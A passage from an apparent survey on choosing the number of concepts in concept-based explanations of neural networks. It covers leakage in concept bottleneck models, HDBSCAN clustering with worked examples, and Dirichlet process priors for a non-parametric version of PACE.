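NEC can still limit K. With three classes, an NEC of 5 leaves 15 non-zero weights, so the model can use at most 15 concepts. De Santis and colleagues object that a class whose images vary, such as pineapples in a field and peeled pineapples, can need many concepts even if each image needs only a few. They instead count the fewest concepts needed to make up 95% of the total contribution to a class score, ignoring signs, and average this count over images and classes. If five concepts contribute 5, 3, 1.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first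 three make up 9.5 of the total of 10, so the count is 3.

By this count, they found a serious leak in VLG-CBM itself. When they replaced its concepts with random words, it came close to the accuracy of the original bird classifier while using only about 1.5 concepts per decision. VLG-CBM assigns each concept to certain classes and looks for it only in images of those classes. If "umbrella" belongs to the albatross, the model learns to give a high umbrella score to albatrosses, and the concept becomes another name for the class. Accuracy fell substantially when they labelled every concept across all images. (The model by Sun and colleagues also labels each training image only with concepts assigned to its class, so the same objection seems to apply to it.)

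### Selecting concepts for each input

A model can use five concepts per class and still use thousands for one image, because different classes use different concepts. With 1,000 classes, an NEC of 5 allows 5,000 non-zero weights. Schrodi and colleagues therefore count a concept as active for an image if it has a non-zero score and a non-zero weight for at least one class. In earlier models, typically about 90% of the available concepts were active for each input. Label-free CBM used about 4,200 concepts per ImageNet image, and VLG-CBM used about 3,000 despite its NEC of 5.

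This count is strict, because it includes concepts that barely affect the answer, such as one that slightly lowers the score of an unlikely class. But a reader who wants to know why the model preferred one class to all others would have to consider every active concept.

Their own model, UCBM, compares the embedding with each concept vector and passes only the highest scores to a linear label predictor. On ImageNet, UCBM used 42 of 3,000 concepts per image and reached 79.32% accuracy, against 78.09% for Label-free CBM and 80.9% for the original network. A version with yes-or-no switches for the concepts left about 2,000 active. When Schrodi and colleagues allowed fewer concepts per image, accuracy fell quickly with random concepts but stayed high with the extracted ones.

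Selection makes each explanation sparse, but it does not determine K, the total number of concepts. In the experiments, accuracy kept rising as K increased. A larger set can contain more specific concepts, which would be a good reason for the improvement. However, the choice of which 42 concepts to keep can also carry information about the class, and a larger set offers more possible choices. We cannot tell these two explanations apart from the accuracy curve.

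### Splitting the decision into a hierarchy

Wang and Paschke divide the concepts among the steps of a decision tree. They average the CLIP embeddings of each class, group similar classes into a tree, and give every branching point its own concepts. For a photograph of a cat, the first step separates animals from vehicles, and later steps narrow the choice to domesticated animals and then to cats. The probability of a class is essentially the product of the probabilities along its path. For one misclassified picture, the three steps had probabilities of 100%, 69.24% and 99.21%, which multiply to 68.69%, so nearly all the uncertainty came from the middle step.

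The tree keeps unrelated concepts out of most decisions. In the cat example, an ordinary bottleneck model relied partly on "vehicle body paint" and "side doors", which were in the tree's vehicle branch. On CIFAR-10 with 60 concepts, the tree reached 91.59% accuracy with about 7 effective concepts per class, while LaBo reached 90.93% with about 58. With random phrases as concepts, the tree's accuracy was 76.46%, compared with 89.20% for the ordinary model.

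By their proposition, a tree with *m* branching points needs on the order of *m* × *d* random concepts, instead of *d*, before they stop losing information. The problem therefore remains, but at a larger K. When each of the four branching points received 64 random phrases, accuracy was 88.94%, almost the same as the 89.68% of an ordinary model with 64 in total. More branching points make the tree more resistant, but they also leave fewer concepts for each step, which lowers accuracy with real concepts. The user also has to choose the size of the tree as well as K.

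A tree can also make a correct prediction for the wrong reasons. One correct prediction of "bowling" drew on "colored cue ball markings", which belong to billiards.

Wang and Paschke measure how much the concepts' meaning matters by the gain in accuracy when real concepts replace random phrases, as a fraction of the accuracy with random phrases. On CIFAR-10, this is about 20% for the tree and 2% for LaBo. They use the ratio to compare models at the same K, but it could also help in choosing K. With no concepts, accuracy is at chance for both real and random sets, and once K reaches *d* in an ordinary bottleneck model, both can match the full embedding. The advantage of real concepts must therefore peak somewhere in between. The peak's position would still depend on *d*, so it would indicate where meaning adds most to accuracy, not how many concepts exist.

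### When leakage is useful

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake because most concept lists are incomplete. If nobody listed "scales", a model restricted to the listed concepts may be unable to recognise reptiles. He trained models on bird photographs with only 22 concepts. A model designed to avoid leakage reached 47.61% accuracy, while another that used 500 unnamed values alongside the concepts reached 73.31% and recognised the concepts about equally well.

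He calls leakage "benign" if it meets two conditions. The additional information must supply what the listed concepts lack for predicting the class, and the information about each concept must be in the part of the model that changes when a person corrects that concept. To encourage this, he adds a training penalty for wrong predictions made after all concept scores have been set to their true values. Some leaky models that hardly improved when people corrected their concepts did improve when trained with the penalty.

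He also compared the five largest weights for each class in the two models. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same, nearly as many as between two training runs of the model without leakage (4.45). This suggests that the leaky model uses the named concepts in a similar way, but its explanation is still incomplete. The deletion test with LaBo showed that many small weights can together outweigh five large ones, and the additional 26 points of accuracy must come largely from the 500 unnamed values.

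Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a model without leakage also cannot fully explain its predictions if its list of concepts is incomplete. That seems too strong, because if the predictions depend only on the listed concepts, those concepts do explain them, including the wrong predictions. They cannot explain why the bird belongs to its true species. The choice is between fully explaining a poor classifier and partly explaining a good one, and a hospital might reasonably prefer the second if doctors can still correct the concepts they know about.

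How useful accuracy is for choosing K therefore depends on whether the model permits leakage. If the design actually blocks leakage, low accuracy can reveal that concepts are missing, as with the 22 bird concepts, though high accuracy cannot show that some are superfluous. If the model is allowed to use unnamed values for information the concepts lack, it can be accurate with almost any K. Users could then choose the concepts they want to check and correct, up to the number they can read, and test whether corrections improve the predictions. However, the training penalty requires true concept labels. Patterns that an algorithm extracts from unlabelled embeddings have no such labels, so K has to come from the embeddings themselves or from someone's judgement.

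## Density-based clustering, which returns its own number of clusters

Density-based clustering treats a cluster as a region where points lie close together, surrounded by emptier space. Users decide how dense and how large a group must be to count as a cluster, and the method calculates K, the number of concepts, so users do not set it. The method labels points in the emptier space as noise and assigns them to no cluster.

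### From one radius to every radius

DBSCAN, a method from 1996, needs a radius and a minimum number of neighbours. A point with enough neighbours within the radius is a core point. DBSCAN joins core points that lie within the radius of one another into a cluster, adds other points that lie within the radius of a core point, and labels the rest as noise.

Adding a lone point at 3000 to the four pairs from the silhouette example (0, 1, 10, 11, 1000, 1001, 1010 and 1011) gives nine points. If one neighbour within the radius is enough to form a cluster, a radius of 5 gives four clusters, a radius of 50 gives two and a radius of 1,000 gives one. Choosing the radius therefore replaces choosing K. *Improving the open cluster census* (2020), a comparison of methods for finding star clusters, notes that a single radius works badly when clusters differ in density.

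HDBSCAN, a later method, considers all radii at once. Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues (2024) describe its steps in an appendix to *Beyond Scalars*, a study of vision transformers:

1. For every point, find the core distance, which is the distance to its *k*-th nearest neighbour. It is small in dense regions and large in sparse ones.
2. For every pair of points, compute the mutual reachability distance, the largest of their two core distances and the ordinary distance between them:

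$$d_{\text{mreach}}(a,b)=\max\{\text{core}_k(a),\ \text{core}_k(b),\ d(a,b)\}$$

3. Connect all the points with the set of links that has the smallest total length by this measure (the minimum spanning tree).
4. Remove the links one by one, longest first, so that the data fall apart into smaller and smaller groups.
5. Condense this hierarchy using a minimum cluster size *m*. If a cut separates fewer than *m* points from a group, those points drop out and the group continues. If both parts have at least *m* points, they become two new clusters.
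6. Select the clusters that persist over the widest range of densities, where density is λ = 1/distance.

The usual measure of persistence in step 6 is the stability of a cluster C:

$$S(C)=\sum_{p\in C}(\lambda_p-\lambda_{\text{birth}})$$

Here $\lambda_{\text{birth}}$ is the density at which the cluster appears, and $\lambda_p$ is the density at which point *p* leaves it. HDBSCAN keeps a cluster if its stability exceeds the total stability of the clusters selected within it. By default, it does not select the whole dataset as a cluster.

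With *k* = 1 and *m* = 2 in the nine-point example, HDBSCAN first cuts the longest link (1,989), and the point at 3000 drops out as noise. The next cut, at 989, leaves two groups of four. The cuts at 9 split each group into two pairs, and the cuts at 1 dissolve the pairs. A group of four has a stability of 4 × (1/9 − 1/989) = 0.44. Each of its two pairs has a stability of 2 × (1 − 1/9) = 1.78, for a total of 3.56. Because the pairs have the higher total, HDBSCAN keeps them and returns four clusters, whereas choosing by silhouette score gave two.

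This result depends on measuring persistence in units of λ, or 1/distance. The groups of four survive while the distance shrinks from 989 to 9, and the pairs only while it shrinks from 9 to 1, but the second range is about eight times as wide in λ. HDBSCAN therefore tends to favour small, tight clusters. *A Hybrid Approach To Hierarchical Density-based Cluster Selection* (2019) reports that, with a low minimum cluster size, HDBSCAN breaks dense regions into "micro-clusters". The paper proposes a distance threshold to stop further splitting, which adds another setting to choose.

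The number of clusters changes with both *k* and *m*:

| *k* | Minimum cluster size *m* | Clusters | Noise points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 or 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 or more | 0 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

With *k* = 2, each point's second-nearest neighbour is in the other pair of its group, so the core distances rise to 9 or 10. By mutual reachability distance, the two points in a pair are then no closer to each other than the two pairs are, so the pairs no longer form separate clusters.

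### Fourteen clusters for two motifs

In *Global Concept Explanations for Graphs by Contrastive Learning*, Teufel and Friederich (2024) explain neural networks that process graphs, such as molecules represented as atoms and bonds. Their network marks the parts of each graph that matter for its prediction and computes an embedding of those parts. An additional training objective gives similar structures similar embeddings. They cluster the embeddings with HDBSCAN because there may be no good estimate of the number of concepts for an unfamiliar task.

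In a test on 1,000 artificial graphs, each containing either a house-shaped motif or a ring of five nodes, HDBSCAN returned 14 clusters. Each cluster contained only one of the two motifs, and the clusters differed in how the motif was attached to the rest of the graph.

Fourteen is too many if K should equal the number of motifs, but the embeddings contained the differences HDBSCAN found. Such differences can be useful. In a network that predicts how well molecules dissolve in water, one cluster contained amine groups at the end of carbon chains and another amine groups attached to rings. Teufel and Friederich consider this separation desirable, since a group's effect can depend on its surroundings.

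In another test, with 10,000 coloured graphs and four motifs, the network and an earlier version without the additional training objective predicted about equally well, with R² values of 0.98 and 0.97. With the same clustering settings, however, HDBSCAN found an average of 18.6 clusters in the new network and 7.8 in the old one. An inferred K can therefore more than double while the quality of the predictions barely changes. Over five training runs of the new network, the number of clusters had a standard deviation of 4.1.

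On about 6,500 molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, the method identified azide, epoxide and aromatic amine groups, all of which chemists had already linked to mutations. The earlier explainers it was compared with had mainly found the nitro group. But haloalkenes appeared in the method's results as evidence both for and against mutations.

### Patches without a concept

Vielhaben and colleagues applied HDBSCAN to the embeddings of four vision transformers with the same architecture but different training, to compare the embeddings rather than explain single predictions. For each layer, they used 315,770 embeddings, one per image from a quarter of the ImageNet training set. The number of concepts and its growth from layer to layer both differed between models. In the network trained on class labels, the number rose sharply at the tenth of twelve layers, where embeddings began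 to separate by class.

Vielhaben and colleagues call the share of points labelled as noise "rather high", though it fell in later layers. They suspect that some concepts had too few examples to form dense regions. Their minimum cluster size was 50, so a pattern that appears in 30 patches cannot form a cluster. With four times as many images, the pattern might appear in 120 patches and could then become a concept.

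If cluster membership is the explanation, a patch left unassigned as noise has no explanation. Teufel and Friederich avoid this for new molecules by assigning each one to the concept with the nearest cluster centre. Every new molecule then gets a concept, as it would with k-means, even if it doesn't closely resemble any concept.

Unassigned points matter less in *DUNE*, by Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), which splits neurons that respond to several unrelated things into subunits. For each neuron, the method collects the image patches that activate it most and computes how much each neuron in the previous layer contributed to each activation. HDBSCAN groups these lists of contributions, and each group becomes a subunit. One neuron split into two subunits and another into four. The method divides the neuron's incoming weights among the subunits so that their outputs add up exactly to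 the original activation. Patches that HDBSCAN leaves unassigned as noise do not help define the subunits, but the subunits still respond to them.

Here, clustering infers the number of concepts in one neuron. Bağcı and colleagues point out that subunits of different neurons may encode the same concept, so adding up the subunits across neurons would overstate K for the whole layer.

### What takes the place of K

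Since clusters do not overlap, a minimum cluster size of *m* allows at most *n*/*m* clusters for *n* points, or 6,315 in the study of vision transformers. If *m* stays fixed, this limit grows with the data, so HDBSCAN is non-parametric in the sense used here. If the user instead sets *m* to 1% of the data, there can never be more than 100 clusters.

Several studies outside explainability show how much the number of clusters can change with the minimum cluster size. *Segment-Based Credit Scoring Using Latent Clusters in the Variational Autoencoder* (2018) clustered embeddings of bank customers. A minimum size of 3,000 gave six clusters and left 23% of the data as noise, while 5,000 gave three clusters and 12% noise. *A Fuzzy Classification Framework to Identify Equivalent Atoms in Complex Materials* (2023) also found that the number of groups generally fell as the minimum size rose, but it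 found no clear pattern in the number of noise points.

The number of clusters can also stay the same over a wide range of settings and then drop suddenly. In *A census of ρ Oph candidate members from Gaia DR2* (2019), a study of young stars, HDBSCAN found two clusters at every minimum cluster size from 20 to 58 and none above 58. A number that stays the same over such a wide range is some evidence that the clusters are real, but the user has to try many settings to find that range.

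*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) includes a much larger search of this kind, on embeddings of texts written by language models. It covers minimum cluster sizes from 3 to 100 and ten values of *k* for each of twelve topics, for a total of 11,760 fits. The median number of clusters stayed at 8 or more for minimum sizes up to 15 and never fell below 3.5. At a given minimum size, *k* = 1 produced the most clusters. The search supports the conclusion that the texts form more than two clusters on most topics, but it doesn't support any exact number.

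High-dimensional embeddings usually also require choosing a way to reduce their dimensions, because distances between points become less informative as the number of dimensions grows. Vielhaben and colleagues considered density-based clustering infeasible with the original 768 dimensions, so they first reduced them to 50 with UMAP, which tries to keep neighbouring points together. However, UMAP does not fully preserve density, which HDBSCAN relies on. *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* (2023), which explains image classifiers, uses PCA for the reduction and OPTICS, another density-based method, for the clustering.

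Instead of K, Vielhaben and colleagues had to set three parameters for UMAP, two for HDBSCAN and the rule for selecting clusters. They selected the smallest clusters in the hierarchy rather than selecting by stability, assuming that concepts are fairly uniform in size. They tuned the parameters to maximise a score that compares density within and between clusters. They therefore still searched over several fits, although the score no longer selected K directly.

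Their results also show why a good score is not enough. In the last layers of the network trained on class labels, the clusters scored well, but UMAP reproduced the original distances poorly and repeated runs agreed less with each other. UMAP may therefore have produced some of the separation between clusters.

Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe (2026) replace K with a less sensitive setting in *CENDRe*, an explainer for networks that classify signals over time. They use k-means to compress the embeddings into 50 small clusters, then merge these into concepts with either HDBSCAN or the silhouette score. They also tested numbers of small clusters spanning three orders of magnitude. This setting accounted for 14% of the variance in how well the concepts matched known patterns when they used HDBSCAN and 2% when they used the silhouette score, whereas the random seed accounted for 70%. These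 figures concern the quality of the concepts, and the number of concepts may have varied more. Starting from 50 small clusters also limits the number of concepts to 50.

### Comparisons with k-means

The clearest evidence against density-based clustering comes from *GCExplainer*, which tested k-means and DBSCAN on an artificial graph with 80 house-shaped motifs attached to a base of 300 nodes. The researchers listed eight concepts they expected to find, such as the top node of a house. K-means recovered between two and six of them, depending on the layer and the dimensionality reduction method. DBSCAN recovered none in any of the 20 settings, because it grouped nodes from the same house instead of nodes in the same position across many houses, such as the top nodes.

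DBSCAN did better on completeness, reaching 0.964 after reduction with UMAP, equal to the best result for k-means. If each cluster had contained a whole house, the best guess would have been right for only two of the house's five nodes, since a house has one top node, two middle nodes and two bottom nodes. Even with every base node correct, accuracy would then have been (300 + 160)/700, or 66%. The clusters found after UMAP must therefore mostly have separated the types of node, even if they matched none of the eight expected concepts.

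The comparison says little about HDBSCAN, since DBSCAN uses a single radius. *GCExplainer* also cautions that the methods produced different numbers of clusters.

For text, the best-known method that uses HDBSCAN is BERTopic. It computes an embedding for each text with the language model BERT, reduces the dimensions with UMAP, clusters the results with HDBSCAN and picks out characteristic words for each cluster. Wang and colleagues compared it with VALC, their explainer with K Gaussian concepts, and with CETopic, which uses UMAP and k-means. They measured faithfulness by predicting BERT's output from the concepts. In a second test, they removed concepts that led BERT astray and measured its accuracy afterwards:

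| Collection | Measure | BERTopic | CETopic | VALC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | Faithfulness | 17.2% | 79.2% | 89.8% |
| 20 Newsgroups | Accuracy after editing | 60.76% | 61.93% | 62.54% |
| M10 | Faithfulness | 87.6% | 96.4% | 99.5% |
| M10 | Accuracy after editing | 76.79% | 79.18% | 80.74% |
| BBC News | Faithfulness | 64.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| BBC News | Accuracy after editing | 95.52% | 96.86% | 96.41% |

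BERTopic did worst throughout. On 20 Newsgroups, it trailed by 72.6 percentage points in faithfulness but by less than 2 in the editing test. Documents that HDBSCAN labels as noise could partly explain why the faithfulness gap was so much larger, since they have no topic to predict from.

However, Wang and colleagues fixed the number of topics at 100 for all three methods, so the results do not show how BERTopic performs when the number is determined from the data. The comparison with CETopic suggests that the clustering method matters, though BERTopic and CETopic also differ in how they choose words.

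Other comparisons found smaller differences between k-means and HDBSCAN. Vielhaben and colleagues gave k-means the number of clusters that HDBSCAN found, then checked how often a layer's concepts were most similar to those of a neighbouring layer, as one would expect. On image patches, HDBSCAN did slightly better for two models and equally well for the other two. Holzapfel and colleagues found that k-means matched the known patterns slightly better, but that HDBSCAN's concepts had more accurate importance scores. K-means had an advantage in matching the patterns because they had used that measure to choose the best of five values of K for it.

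### Data with no separate clusters

K-means always returns K clusters, even if the data form a single connected shape. Von Wegner and Hermann (2026), in *Clustering without clusters*, studied four simulated systems whose data form such a shape, and recordings of electrical brain activity. For k-means, they set K to the median of the values selected using seven scores, including the silhouette. This gave about four to eight clusters for the simulated systems and five for the brain recordings. HDBSCAN returned one cluster in every case.

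The scores could not have indicated a single cluster, because the procedure only tests values of K from four upwards. But k-means placed its centres in nearly the same regions in repeated simulations, so someone who chose K by stability could also have mistaken these divisions for real clusters.

A network's embeddings might also form a continuum, for example if fine stripes shade gradually into plain surfaces. HDBSCAN could then return one large cluster, which would describe the density correctly but explain very little. Using k-means to divide the continuum into five parts might be more useful to readers, as long as they don't treat the division as a finding about the network.

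### One cluster per point

Like k-means, HDBSCAN cannot assign a patch to two clusters, even if the patch shows both grass and a paw. Such a patch must join the grass cluster or the paw cluster, be labelled as noise or, if similar patches are common, form a cluster with them. Dividing inputs into smaller pieces reduces the problem but does not remove it, because even a single word can combine several concepts, as "queens" combines royal, female and plural.

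Teufel and Friederich found such a combined cluster in their coloured graphs. One motif lowered the predicted value by 1 and another lowered it by 2. Graphs containing both formed their own cluster, with an effect of −3. The prediction is correct, but the explanation has three concepts for two motifs, and a reader has to notice that the third is the sum of the other two.

If *m* motifs can occur in any combination, there can be up to $2^m-1$ clusters, one for each non-empty combination, or 1,023 for ten motifs. The inferred number is then the number of combinations common enough to form dense regions, not the number of motifs.

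HDBSCAN can also give each point a score for every cluster. Vielhaben and colleagues compute these scores from the distance to each cluster's densest points and the density at which the point would join the cluster. They interpret the scores as probabilities, so the scores for one patch cannot add up to more than 1. A patch with 0.5 for grass and 0.5 for paw might contain both, or it might contain only one and be hard to classify. Methods that let several concepts be active in one input can represent all 1,023 combinations of one or more of ten concepts.

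## Dirichlet process models, which infer the number of concepts

HDBSCAN assigns each point to one cluster or to none. PACE describes an image as a mixture of several concepts, but users must choose the number of concepts, K, in advance. A standard way to remove this requirement from models like PACE is to replace the Dirichlet distribution, which produces lists of K proportions, with a Dirichlet process, which produces infinitely long lists in which a limited number of entries add up to almost 1. The number of concepts the model uses then depends on the data.

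### Breaking a stick

A Dirichlet process has two settings. The base distribution H is where the concepts come from: for Gaussian concepts, it generates their centres and covariance matrices. The concentration parameter $\alpha$, a positive number, governs how many concepts share most of the total. Ross, Markwick and Tiwari (2026), in *dirichletprocess*, a software package for fitting such models, build the proportions by repeatedly breaking a stick of length 1:

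$$w_k = v_k\prod_{l=1}^{k-1}(1-v_l), \qquad v_k \sim \text{Beta}(1,\alpha)$$

Each $v_k$ is a random fraction between 0 and 1. The first concept gets the fraction $v_1$ of the stick, the second gets the fraction $v_2$ of what remains, and so on. If the first three fractions are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, the proportions are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.15, which leaves 0.15 for all later concepts.

Each break takes an average of 1/(1 + $\alpha$) of the remaining stick, which is half if $\alpha$ = 1 and one eleventh if $\alpha$ = 10. After T breaks, the expected remainder is $(\alpha/(1+\alpha))^T$. For T = 20, this is less than a millionth of the original stick with $\alpha$ = 1 and about 15% with $\alpha$ = 10.

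A computer cannot store an infinite list, so the user stops at a truncation level T and gives the last concept whatever is left of the stick. *Anomaly Detection by Clustering DINO Embeddings using a Dirichlet Process Mixture* (2025) does this with embeddings from the image model DINO, though its aim is to detect anomalies, not to explain the model. According to the paper, if T is large enough, the truncated model is more flexible than an ordinary Gaussian mixture because components it does not need can vanish.

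PACE's flower photographs show how large T might have to be. The training set has 7,169 images of 197 patches each, or 1,412,293 patches. With $\alpha$ = 10 and T = 100, we would expect about 100 patches to fall beyond the hundredth concept. With T = 200, the expected number beyond the last concept is below 0.01. Explaining the embeddings may still take more than 200 concepts, so a user who finds nearly all T concepts in use should refit with a larger T. Without refitting, T is an upper limit on K, so the number of concepts cannot keep growing with the data.

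### One patch at a time

The same model has a second description, the Chinese restaurant process, in which customers enter a restaurant with unlimited tables and choose where to sit. Here the customers are patches and the tables are clusters. In the version that Gershman and Blei give, patch *n* joins an existing cluster *k*, which already has $m_k$ patches, or starts a new one with these probabilities:

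$$P(\text{join } k) = \frac{m_k}{n-1+\alpha}, \qquad P(\text{new cluster}) = \frac{\alpha}{n-1+\alpha}$$

Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and four patches form a cluster of three and a cluster of one. The fifth patch joins the larger cluster with probability 3/5, joins the smaller one with probability 1/5, and starts a new cluster with probability 1/5.

The order of the patches does not affect the result. The probability of a complete grouping depends only on the number of clusters K and their sizes $N_k$:

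$$p(\text{grouping}) = \frac{\alpha^K}{\alpha(\alpha+1)\cdots(\alpha+N-1)}\,(N_1-1)!\,(N_2-1)!\cdots(N_K-1)!$$

For four patches and $\alpha$ = 1, a given grouping into three and one has probability 2/24, while a given grouping into two and two has probability 1/24. The process therefore favours clusters of uneven size, which is its main weakness as a way of counting concepts.

Since patch *i* starts a new cluster with probability $\alpha/(\alpha+i-1)$, the expected number of clusters among N patches is

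$$\mathbb{E}[K] = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+i-1}$$

| Patches | $\alpha$ = 0.1 | $\alpha$ = 1 | $\alpha$ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5 | 5.2 | 24 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 9.8 | 70 |
| 1,412,293 (flowers) | 2.5 | 14.7 | 119 |

Gershman and Blei summarise this growth as $\alpha \log N$. The approximation is close for $\alpha = 1$, but for 10,000 patches and $\alpha = 10$ it gives 92 clusters instead of 70. With $\alpha = 8$, the expected number of clusters for the flower patches would be 97, close to the 100 that PACE used. Someone with a rough idea of K can therefore choose $\alpha$ to match it.

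### How data override the prior

These figures come from the prior, which doesn't depend on the embeddings. To account for the embeddings, an algorithm multiplies each probability by how well the patch fits the cluster. For a new cluster, the fit is an average over all the concepts that H could produce.

For example, an algorithm clustering the points 0, 1, 10, 11, 20 and 21 might already have formed {0, 1} and {10, 11} when it reaches 20. If each cluster has a standard deviation of 1 and the distribution H of cluster centres is a Gaussian with mean 10.5 and standard deviation 10, the weight of joining {10, 11} is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ and the weight of starting a new cluster is 0.025$\alpha$. Even with an $\alpha$ of one millionth, the point 20 would almost certainly start a new cluster.

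The point 21 is less clear-cut. The weight of joining 20 is 0.21, and the weight of forming a separate cluster is 0.023$\alpha$. The probability that 21 joins 20 is therefore 90% with $\alpha$ = 1 and 48% with $\alpha$ = 10. The concentration parameter matters most for groups that lie close together.

Gibbs sampling, a common fitting method, runs for many rounds, removing one point at a time and reassigning it to a cluster using such weights. The share of rounds with a given number of clusters estimates that number's probability, so the user gets a distribution over K rather than a single value.

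Users do not have to fix $\alpha$ either. Ross and colleagues give it a Gamma prior and update it during sampling. For a given number of points, the update depends only on the current number of clusters. With 100 clusters among the flower patches and a Gamma(1, 1) prior, $\alpha$ would settle near 8.

The base distribution H is harder to deal with. If the user doubles its standard deviation in all 768 dimensions of an embedding, the weight of a new cluster falls by a factor of about 2⁷⁶⁸ for an embedding near the centre of H, which no sensible value of $\alpha$ could offset. With so many dimensions, the fit to existing clusters also varies by enormous factors. For embeddings this long, K would therefore depend much more on H and on the shape allowed for each concept than on $\alpha$.

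### Sharing concepts between images

PACE needs both concepts shared by all images and separate proportions for each image. A single Dirichlet process over all the patches would provide shared concepts but only one set of proportions, so an unclear patch would be as likely to count as ocean in a photograph of a forest as in one of a beach. With a separate process for each image, no two images would share a concept, because independent draws from a continuous base distribution never produce exactly the same Gaussian.

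*Test-Time Adaptation of Reasoning Strategies with Bayesian Nonparametric Memory* (2026) describes the same dilemma for embeddings of problem-solving strategies from several subjects. "Use modular arithmetic" can help in number theory and in a physics problem with periodic boundaries, so the two subjects should be able to share the strategy but use it to different extents. The paper solves this with a hierarchical Dirichlet process over Gaussians, which a non-parametric PACE would also need.

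Li (2026), in *Analytical Results for Two Exponential Family Distributions in Hierarchical Dirichlet Processes*, defines this model in two levels. With images as the groups, it is

$$G_0 \sim \text{DP}(\alpha_{\text{data}}, H), \qquad G_m \mid G_0 \sim \text{DP}(\alpha_{\text{img}}, G_0)$$

The upper level, $G_0$, is a weighted list of concepts for the whole dataset. Each image *m* has its own process, which uses $G_0$ as its base distribution. Because $G_0$ is discrete, different images draw the same concepts, but in different proportions.

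In the restaurant version, every image is a restaurant and all the restaurants share one menu. Each patch joins a table in its own image or starts a new one, and each new table gets a concept from the menu. Popular concepts have many tables across all images. For example, suppose an image has one table of three patches and another of one patch, and that, across the dataset, six tables have the concept "grass" and four have "sky". If both concentration parameters are 1, the next patch in that image starts a new table with probability 1/5. The new table gets grass with probability 6/11, sky with probability 4/11 and a new concept with probability 1/11. The chance that this patch adds a concept to the dataset is therefore 1/55.

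This lowers the expected number of concepts for the flower photographs. With $\alpha_{\text{img}}$ = 1, an image of 197 patches has about 5.9 tables on average, so 7,169 images have about 42,000. With $\alpha_{\text{data}}$ = 1, these tables have about 11 different concepts, compared with 15 for a single Dirichlet process. Catalano and Del Sole (2025), in *Hierarchical Random Measures without Tables*, give a growth rate of order log(log *n*) for *n* observations. This rate applies when a fixed set of images gets more patches. If new images of the same size are added instead, the number of tables rises in proportion to the number of images, and the expected number of concepts grows logarithmically.

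### PACE without a fixed K

No non-parametric version of PACE or VALC appears to have been published as of early December 2026, although Wang and colleagues suggested one for PACE in 2024. Bottleneck models have a similar gap. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park (2026) groups images into latent classes, which are typical combinations of concepts, such as black wings with a black body. Park leaves it to future work to choose the number of classes with non-parametric Bayesian mixtures. Those mixtures would still not infer the number of concepts, which is 112 for the bird photographs because people had labelled that many.

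The version of PACE below is a derivation. It combines the published steps of PACE with the hierarchical Dirichlet process, and there are no experiments with it. The steps that generate the data become:

1. For the whole dataset, break a stick with fractions $v_k \sim \text{Beta}(1,\alpha_{\text{data}})$ to get concept weights $\beta_1, \beta_2, \dots$
2. For each concept, draw the centre $\mu_k$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma_k$ from H.
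3. For each image *m*, draw the proportions $\theta_m$ from a Dirichlet process with concentration $\alpha_{\text{img}}$ and base weights $\beta$.
4. Using $\theta_m$, draw each patch's concept and embedding, the predicted label and the answer about the altered copy as in PACE.

Steps 1 to 3 replace PACE's draw from a Dirichlet distribution with K entries. They also give the Gaussians a prior, which PACE lacks. With a truncation level T, step 3 becomes a draw from an ordinary Dirichlet distribution with parameters $\alpha_{\text{img}}\beta_1, \dots, \alpha_{\text{img}}\beta_T$.

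The update for the strength of a concept in an image then hardly changes:

$$\gamma_{mk} = \alpha_{\text{img}}\beta_k + \sum_{j=1}^{J}\phi_{mjk}\,a_{mj}$$

As before, $\phi_{mjk}$ is the probability that patch *j* belongs to concept *k*, and $a_{mj}$ is the patch's attention weight. The term $\alpha_{\text{img}}\beta_k$ replaces PACE's fixed $\alpha_k$. In the earlier example with four patches, an unused fourth concept kept its starting strength of 0.1 and made up 7% of the explanation. If $\alpha_{\text{img}}$ = 0.4 and the concept hardly appears in the dataset, with $\beta_4$ = 0.01, its strength falls to 0.004 and its share to 0.3%.

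The update for $\phi$ keeps its form, with T in place of K, but it now penalizes rare concepts. It contains the factor $\exp(\Psi(\gamma_{mk}))$, and $\Psi$ drops steeply near zero ($\Psi(0.1)$ is about −10 and $\Psi(0.01)$ about −101). The update therefore assigns a patch to a concept with little weight in its image only if the patch fits that concept far better than the others.

The dataset weights $\beta$ are new and need an update of their own. A simple option is to choose the fractions $v_k$ that maximise

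$$\sum_{m}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\Big[\alpha_{\text{img}}\beta_k\,\mathbb{E}[\log\theta_{mk}]-\log\Gamma(\alpha_{\text{img}}\beta_k)\Big]+(\alpha_{\text{data}}-1)\sum_{k=1}^{T-1}\log(1-v_k)$$

where $\mathbb{E}[\log\theta_{mk}] = \Psi(\gamma_{mk})-\Psi(\sum_{k'}\gamma_{mk'})$ and $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to all positive numbers. The double sum gives higher weights to concepts that are strong in many images. There is no closed formula for the maximum, so a numerical optimiser has to find it. Published variational methods for the hierarchical process, which Catalano and Del Sole list, instead approximate a whole distribution over the stick-breaking fractions, and so keep track of the uncertainty about them.

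The Gaussians need a larger change. PACE divides by the total weight of the patches in a concept to find its centre, so an empty concept would require dividing zero by zero. A prior avoids this. For concepts with the same spread in every direction, Li gives the expected centre as

$$\hat\mu_k = \frac{\kappa_0\mu_0+N_k\bar e_k}{\kappa_0+N_k}$$

Here $\mu_0$ is the prior centre, $\kappa_0$ is the number of observations it counts for, $N_k$ is the number of patches in the concept and $\bar e_k$ is their average. Each of Li's patches belongs to a single concept, but in this version of PACE, $N_k$ would be the sum of $\phi_{mjk}a_{mj}$ over all patches. An empty concept stays at $\mu_0$, and a large one ends up close to PACE's result.

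However, the model needs a distribution over each Gaussian's centre and covariance matrix, not just a single best value for each. If it chose the best values, as PACE does, an additional Gaussian could only improve the fit. A distribution lets the model average the fit over all the values H allows. Most of these values fit badly, so averaging penalises each additional concept. If a user replaced only PACE's Dirichlet distribution and kept its updates for the Gaussians, the main penalty on K would be missing.

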